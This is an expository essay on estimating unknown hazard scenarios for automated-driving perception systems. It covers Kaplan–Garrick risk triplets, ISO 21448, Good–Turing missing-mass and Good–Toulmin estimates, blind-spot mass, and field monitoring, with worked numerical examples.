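Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a set of triplets,

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N,$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it would do. To answer the critic, they add one more scenario, $s_{N+1}$, defined as everything that isn't elsewhere on the list. The list is now exhaustive, because any scenario either has its own entry or belongs to the new one. But the new entry doesn't describe anything an engineer could test or prevent, so the list is no more informative than before.

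Kaplan and Garrick admit that completing a list of scenarios by adding an "other" category looks like a logical trick. They argue that it helps anyway, because people can then discuss what probability the category should have and what evidence bears on it. Analysts always have one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in the category has happened yet. If one had, they would have listed it separately.

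One proposal is to weigh evidence from accident-free driving with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new information. Suppose a carmaker thinks it equally likely that unlisted scenarios cause an accident once per million hours of driving or once per 100 million hours. After a million hours without such an accident, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 27 percent. After five million hours, it is below 1 percent.

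Analysts move every new scenario onto the list as soon as it happens, so the "other" category in this calculation always shows zero occurrences. A company that discovers a new scenario every month has the same record as one that has found none in ten years. The number of entries each company has had to add would be much better evidence. The triplet also needs a figure for damage, but Kaplan and Garrick explain only how to estimate the frequency.

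The contents of the category also depend on how the analysts made the rest of the list. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) note that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem, which they consider awkward conceptually but not in practice. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, makes the more basic objection that probability requires people to list all the possibilities in advance, which ties their thinking to what they already know. A catch-all entry formally meets this requirement, but the analysts still have to choose a starting probability for something they can't describe.

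Later, Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, described a complete set as all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". The objection persisted, and Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He attributed much of it to choice, since analysts know how to make more complete assessments but regulations don't require them. In his example, one reactor at Fukushima lost its cooling in 2011 because people had not fully understood how the safety logic of certain valves would work under degraded conditions. Some hazards therefore end up under "other" because nobody did the analysis that would have identified them, and assigning a probability to "other" is a poor substitute for that analysis.

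### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Under ISO 21448, carmakers don't have to claim that they have found every hazard. Its definitions state that a functional insufficiency can be known or unknown at any point in a system's life. One clause covers the evaluation of known scenarios. Another covers unknown scenarios, and there the team assesses the residual risk from those that are hazardous. The decision on whether to recommend release comes after both evaluations. A further clause, added in the 2022 edition, covers the system while customers are using it and includes field monitoring.

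To judge the remaining risk, the team needs an *acceptance criterion*, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk. The standard's example is one accident per given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The team then sets a *validation target*, a value it can use to argue that the system meets the criterion, such as a number of hours driven without hazardous behaviour.

An endurance run tests a car under listed and unlisted conditions together, so nobody has to name them. If hazardous behaviour occurs at a constant rate and the car drives $Y$ hours without any, testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about $3/Y$ per hour. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million hours, they need about 30 million hours without hazardous behaviour. A thousand cars driving day and night would take more than three years.

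Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, explain that the standard's method is to keep finding and addressing triggering conditions, and to argue that those still unknown are acceptably unlikely. They object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for when few enough remain. They also expect some to remain in any system this complex. Engineers can foresee that bad light affects a camera, but conditions that consist of complex interactions between the surroundings and the state of the car are difficult or impossible to predict.

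The slides *scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* suggest a practical standard: a set of scenarios is comprehensive if the remaining uncertainty still allows a conclusive statement about safety. The test is sensible because it measures gaps by their effect on the decision, but it can be hard to pass. In the narrower of two results on the slides, the risk is between 3.3 and 86 percent.

### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

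A team with a log of past failures can estimate how much it hasn't seen. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind that has not appeared before. I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, the *Good–Turing estimate* is

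$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a team has logged 2,000 perception failures and identified the triggering condition of each, and 30 of these conditions have appeared only once. The estimated share of future failures with a trigger not yet in the log is then $30/2000$, or 1.5 percent, which is about one in 67.

To see why this works, take one failure out of the log and ask whether its trigger would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999. The answer is yes only if that trigger appears once in the whole log. This is true of 30 of the 2,000 failures. In symbols, if a failure has trigger $j$ with probability $p_j$, and failures are independent, then

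$$\frac{E f_1}{n} = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the expected probability that a new failure has a trigger that none of the $n-1$ earlier failures had. The formula holds however many triggers there are and however common each one is.

The team can also convert the estimate into a rate. If the 2,000 failures occurred over 500,000 hours of driving, the cars fail once every 250 hours on average and should have a failure with a new trigger about every 17,000 hours. This rate is based on how often new triggers have appeared, which is evidence that Kaplan and Garrick's clean record leaves out.

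With 30 single appearances, ordinary chance variation moves the estimate between about 1.2 and 1.8 percent. Estimates from small logs are much less reliable. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, call such estimates fragile because a few more or fewer single appearances can change them greatly. They propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50 percent, by more when single appearances make up a larger share of the sample. In 360 experiments, mostly on language data and artificial distributions, the corrected estimates were competitive with standard ones and often more stable, although for missing mass on the artificial data they roughly matched plain Good–Turing. If no trigger has appeared exactly once, the plain estimate is zero, and so, by their formula, is the corrected one.

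### What the 1.5 percent leaves out

The estimate doesn't show how many triggers are missing. A missing mass of 1.5 percent could come from 30 triggers that each cause 0.05 percent of failures, or from 1,500 that each cause 0.001 percent. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, note that methods for estimating the total number of kinds assume a known minimum probability for each kind. Nobody knows such a minimum for the things that can confuse a camera.

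It also doesn't show how severe the new failures will be. The log counts one failure whether a detector briefly loses a parked van or misses a child.

The log doesn't include failures that nobody noticed. If strange objects are harder to detect, and their misses are harder to recognise afterwards, the log contains too few of them and the 1.5 percent figure is too low.

The formula assumes that future failures come from the same distribution as past ones. That assumption fails when electric scooters arrive or the company installs new software, and nobody can tell from the old log how far off the estimate is.

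Failures also come in clusters. If smoke from a field fire drifts across a road one morning and causes 40 failures, the log will contain 40 cases of smoke from a single event. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, describes the same problem in butterfly collecting, where the days of a trip are more plausibly independent than the individual insects. The team could correct for much of this by counting each trigger once per drive.

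Finally, the estimate depends on how finely the team divides its triggers. If the team merged the 30 single ones into broader entries such as "bad light", the estimate could drop to zero even though the car hadn't changed.

### How far ahead the estimate reaches

Good–Turing concerns only the next failure. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet wanted to look further ahead. He had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two. As Orlitsky and colleagues relate, Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. The answer, in a form due to Good and Toulmin, adds and subtracts these counts in turn:

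$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots - 12 + 6 = 75.$$

For a future sample $t$ times as large as the past one, the expected number of new kinds is

$$U = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots,$$

where $f_k$ is the number of kinds seen exactly $k$ times. Suppose the perception log contains 120 triggers. Thirty appear once, 14 twice, 8 three times, 5 four times and 3 five times, and the other 60 appear at least ten times each. For the next 1,000 failures, $t$ is 0.5 and the formula gives $15 - 3.5 + 1 - 0.3 + 0.1$, or about 12 new triggers. Eriksson has worked out how to put a prediction interval around such a number if the observations are independent. Here the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 21.

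The formula becomes unreliable when the future sample is larger than the past one. For 6,000 more failures, $t$ is 3, and a single trigger that has appeared 20 times contributes a term of $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion. Orlitsky and colleagues limited the effect of these terms by cutting off the series at different places and averaging the results. They proved that such estimates work for future samples up to a multiple of the past one that is proportional to $\log n$, and that no method can do better for every possible distribution. To double that multiple, a team has to square the number of failures in its log, from 2,000 to four million.

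Eriksson's newer method has better guarantees in this middle range. In simulations with about 1,000 observations and five times as many still to come, its 95 percent intervals contained the right answer about 95 percent of the time for seven of the eight distributions tested. For the eighth, with 5,000 equally common kinds, they did so only 78 percent of the time.

A carmaker usually has to look much further ahead. If 100,000 customers each drive 300 hours a year, they cover 30 million hours, which is 60 times the 500,000 hours of testing. At that distance Eriksson, like earlier researchers, assumes that the rare kinds follow a power law, a particular pattern in how quickly kinds become more numerous as they become rarer. The estimate is then

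$$U = S\left((1+t)^{f_1/S} - 1\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of kinds seen so far. With $S = 120$ and $f_1 = 30$, the first year on the road would bring about 215 new triggers. If 42 of the 120 had appeared once instead of 30, it would bring about 386. The power law is also an assumption about exactly those triggers that nobody has seen, so the log can't do much to confirm it.

### Blind-spot mass

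A trigger that has appeared once no longer counts towards the missing mass, but one picture of an old rural stop sign is unlikely to teach a network to recognise it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore count every situation with fewer than $\tau$ examples in the data. If $P(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ and $N_n(x)$ is how often it appears among $n$ examples, the *blind-spot mass* is

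$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, this is the missing mass. A higher threshold gives a higher figure, and the team can choose the threshold based on how many examples the network needs.

A model's accuracy can be split into two parts, one for well-covered situations and one for all others. Suppose a network is right 99 percent of the time in the first group and 80 percent of the time in the second, which makes up 10 percent of use. Its overall accuracy is 97.1 percent, which looks good but hides the lower accuracy in the second group.

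Pal and colleagues tried the measure on body-worn sensors that recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs. They divided a public dataset of 1,533 five-second recordings into 14 activities. Distinguishing the tilt of the sensor as well gave 44 situations, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose with each refinement, although the data stayed the same. For a second dataset of 1,674 recordings, they used a still finer division and found that 94.9 percent of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five examples. They got the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

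They take the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use. This evidence is weak. Sorting 275 patients into narrow diagnoses will leave most diagnoses with fewer than five patients, and the wearable figure depends on how finely the researchers chose to divide the movements. A model may also work in situations with few examples, since networks can generalise.

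Although the paper presents the measure as a Good–Turing method, its results use the observed frequencies as the probabilities, which gives any situation that never appeared a probability of zero. A true Good–Turing estimate would add the share of examples in situations seen exactly five times, so it could only raise the 94.9 percent. None of the data come from driving, but a figure for a perception dataset would also depend on how finely its situations are defined.

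### Finding missing triggers in recorded data

An estimate of the missing mass doesn't identify the missing triggers. Adee, Gansch and colleagues developed a way to look for them and tested it on a network that finds vehicles in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light (*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, 2023).

Two experts first listed what they thought could make the network miss a vehicle, such as another object hiding it, reflections or the weather. The researchers turned this list into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, and learned the probabilities from 80 percent of the recordings. In the remaining 20 percent, they looked for cases that were very improbable under the model. If more than 5 percent of the cases in a scene were among the rarest 5 percent,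 the experts checked the scene for a cause missing from the diagram.

On average, only 3.7 percent of the test scenes needed review, which greatly reduced the work. In the analysis of missed vehicles, the experts examined 62 scenes and saw a possible new trigger in 33 of them. Their suggestions included dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions and cars loaded on a trailer. Some of the scenes contained errors in the human labels.

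The researchers then tested suggestions by adding them to the diagram and checking whether fewer scenes looked improbable. Adding traffic density reduced the number by about 25 percent for missed vehicles and about 50 percent for hidden ones, so the experts accepted it. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving increased the number by 29 percent, so the experts rejected it. The difference between motorways and cities remained undecided because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from cities.

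The method used evidence, rather than another round of brainstorming, to find a gap that two specialists had left in their own model. It is limited to what the cars recorded. Adee and colleagues could not test the cars on trailers because trailers were not labelled in the data, and they acknowledge that the model might still be incomplete after many rounds. An improbable scene can also be due to chance rather than a gap in the model.

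### Field monitoring as evidence about the catalogue

Customers' cars soon cover far more hours than test cars, so they are the best source of new triggers. They also let engineers check the estimates. The team in the example predicted between 3 and 21 new triggers in the next 1,000 failures. If it finds 30, the prediction was wrong, perhaps because the world has changed, customers drive in different places from the test drivers, or the engineers have started to divide triggers more finely. If it finds 12, that is some evidence that the log represents current driving, but not that the catalogue is complete.

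As in a test of saturation, the team has to set its sorting rules in advance. It also has to restart its count after a major software update, because the old failures came from a different system.

In his doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) criticises the habit of treating safety modelling as a one-time task, since ontological uncertainty always remains in a changing environment. Field monitoring is a reasonable response, but it raises an ethical problem that testing on closed tracks does not, because the public is already exposed to a hazard when the company learns of it.

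### Rare and severe failures

The strongest objection to all these estimates is that they give the least information about the failures that matter most. A trigger that causes one in 100,000 failures has a 98 percent chance of being absent from a log of 2,000, yet it could still account for most of the risk. Suppose the team has studied the listed triggers and built in protection, so that one in a million of the failures they cause kills someone, compared with one in a thousand for unlisted triggers. The unlisted triggers, at 1.5 percent of failures, would then cause about 94 percent of deaths.

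As a partial reply, Pal and colleagues propose weighting each situation by its consequences. In their illustration, a fall counts five times as much as walking. This works for situations that are rare but known, but the team would have to choose a weight for an unknown situation without knowing what the situation is.

Assuming the worst instead would give the team a result too pessimistic to be useful. With one new trigger every 17,000 hours, the example fleet would have about 60,000 failures with new triggers per billion hours. If the company allows 10 fatal incidents per billion hours, as in the earlier risk budget example, these failures alone would use up the allowance if one in 6,000 were fatal. The company has no data to show that the true share is lower.

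Another approach is to apply Good–Turing only to the severe failures. If the log contains 15 of these, and three have triggers that appear only once among the 15, the chance that the next severe failure has a new trigger is about 20 percent. This estimate is more relevant than 1.5 percent, but the sample is so small that a fourth such failure among the 15 would raise it to 27 percent.

Kaplan and Garrick point out that every alternative has unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness by itself is no reason to prefer one option over another. Human drivers, for example, also meet hazards that nobody has listed. This is a good answer to anyone who would ban automated cars just because their hazard lists have gaps. But the comparison is uneven, because crash statistics for human drivers already include deaths from unlisted causes. A new automated car has no such record, and the endurance run that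 would provide one takes millions of hours.

Burton and McDermid conclude that engineers should also build *resilient* systems, which can absorb events that nobody foresaw. A car that slows down whenever its camera and lidar disagree doesn't need a catalogue entry for mirrors or mattresses. Resilience reduces the harm from unlisted triggers without anyone having to count them, and they say the standard's approach does not address it. It works only if something in the car detects a problem. If the camera and lidar both miss an obstacle, their readings agree and the car doesn't slow down.
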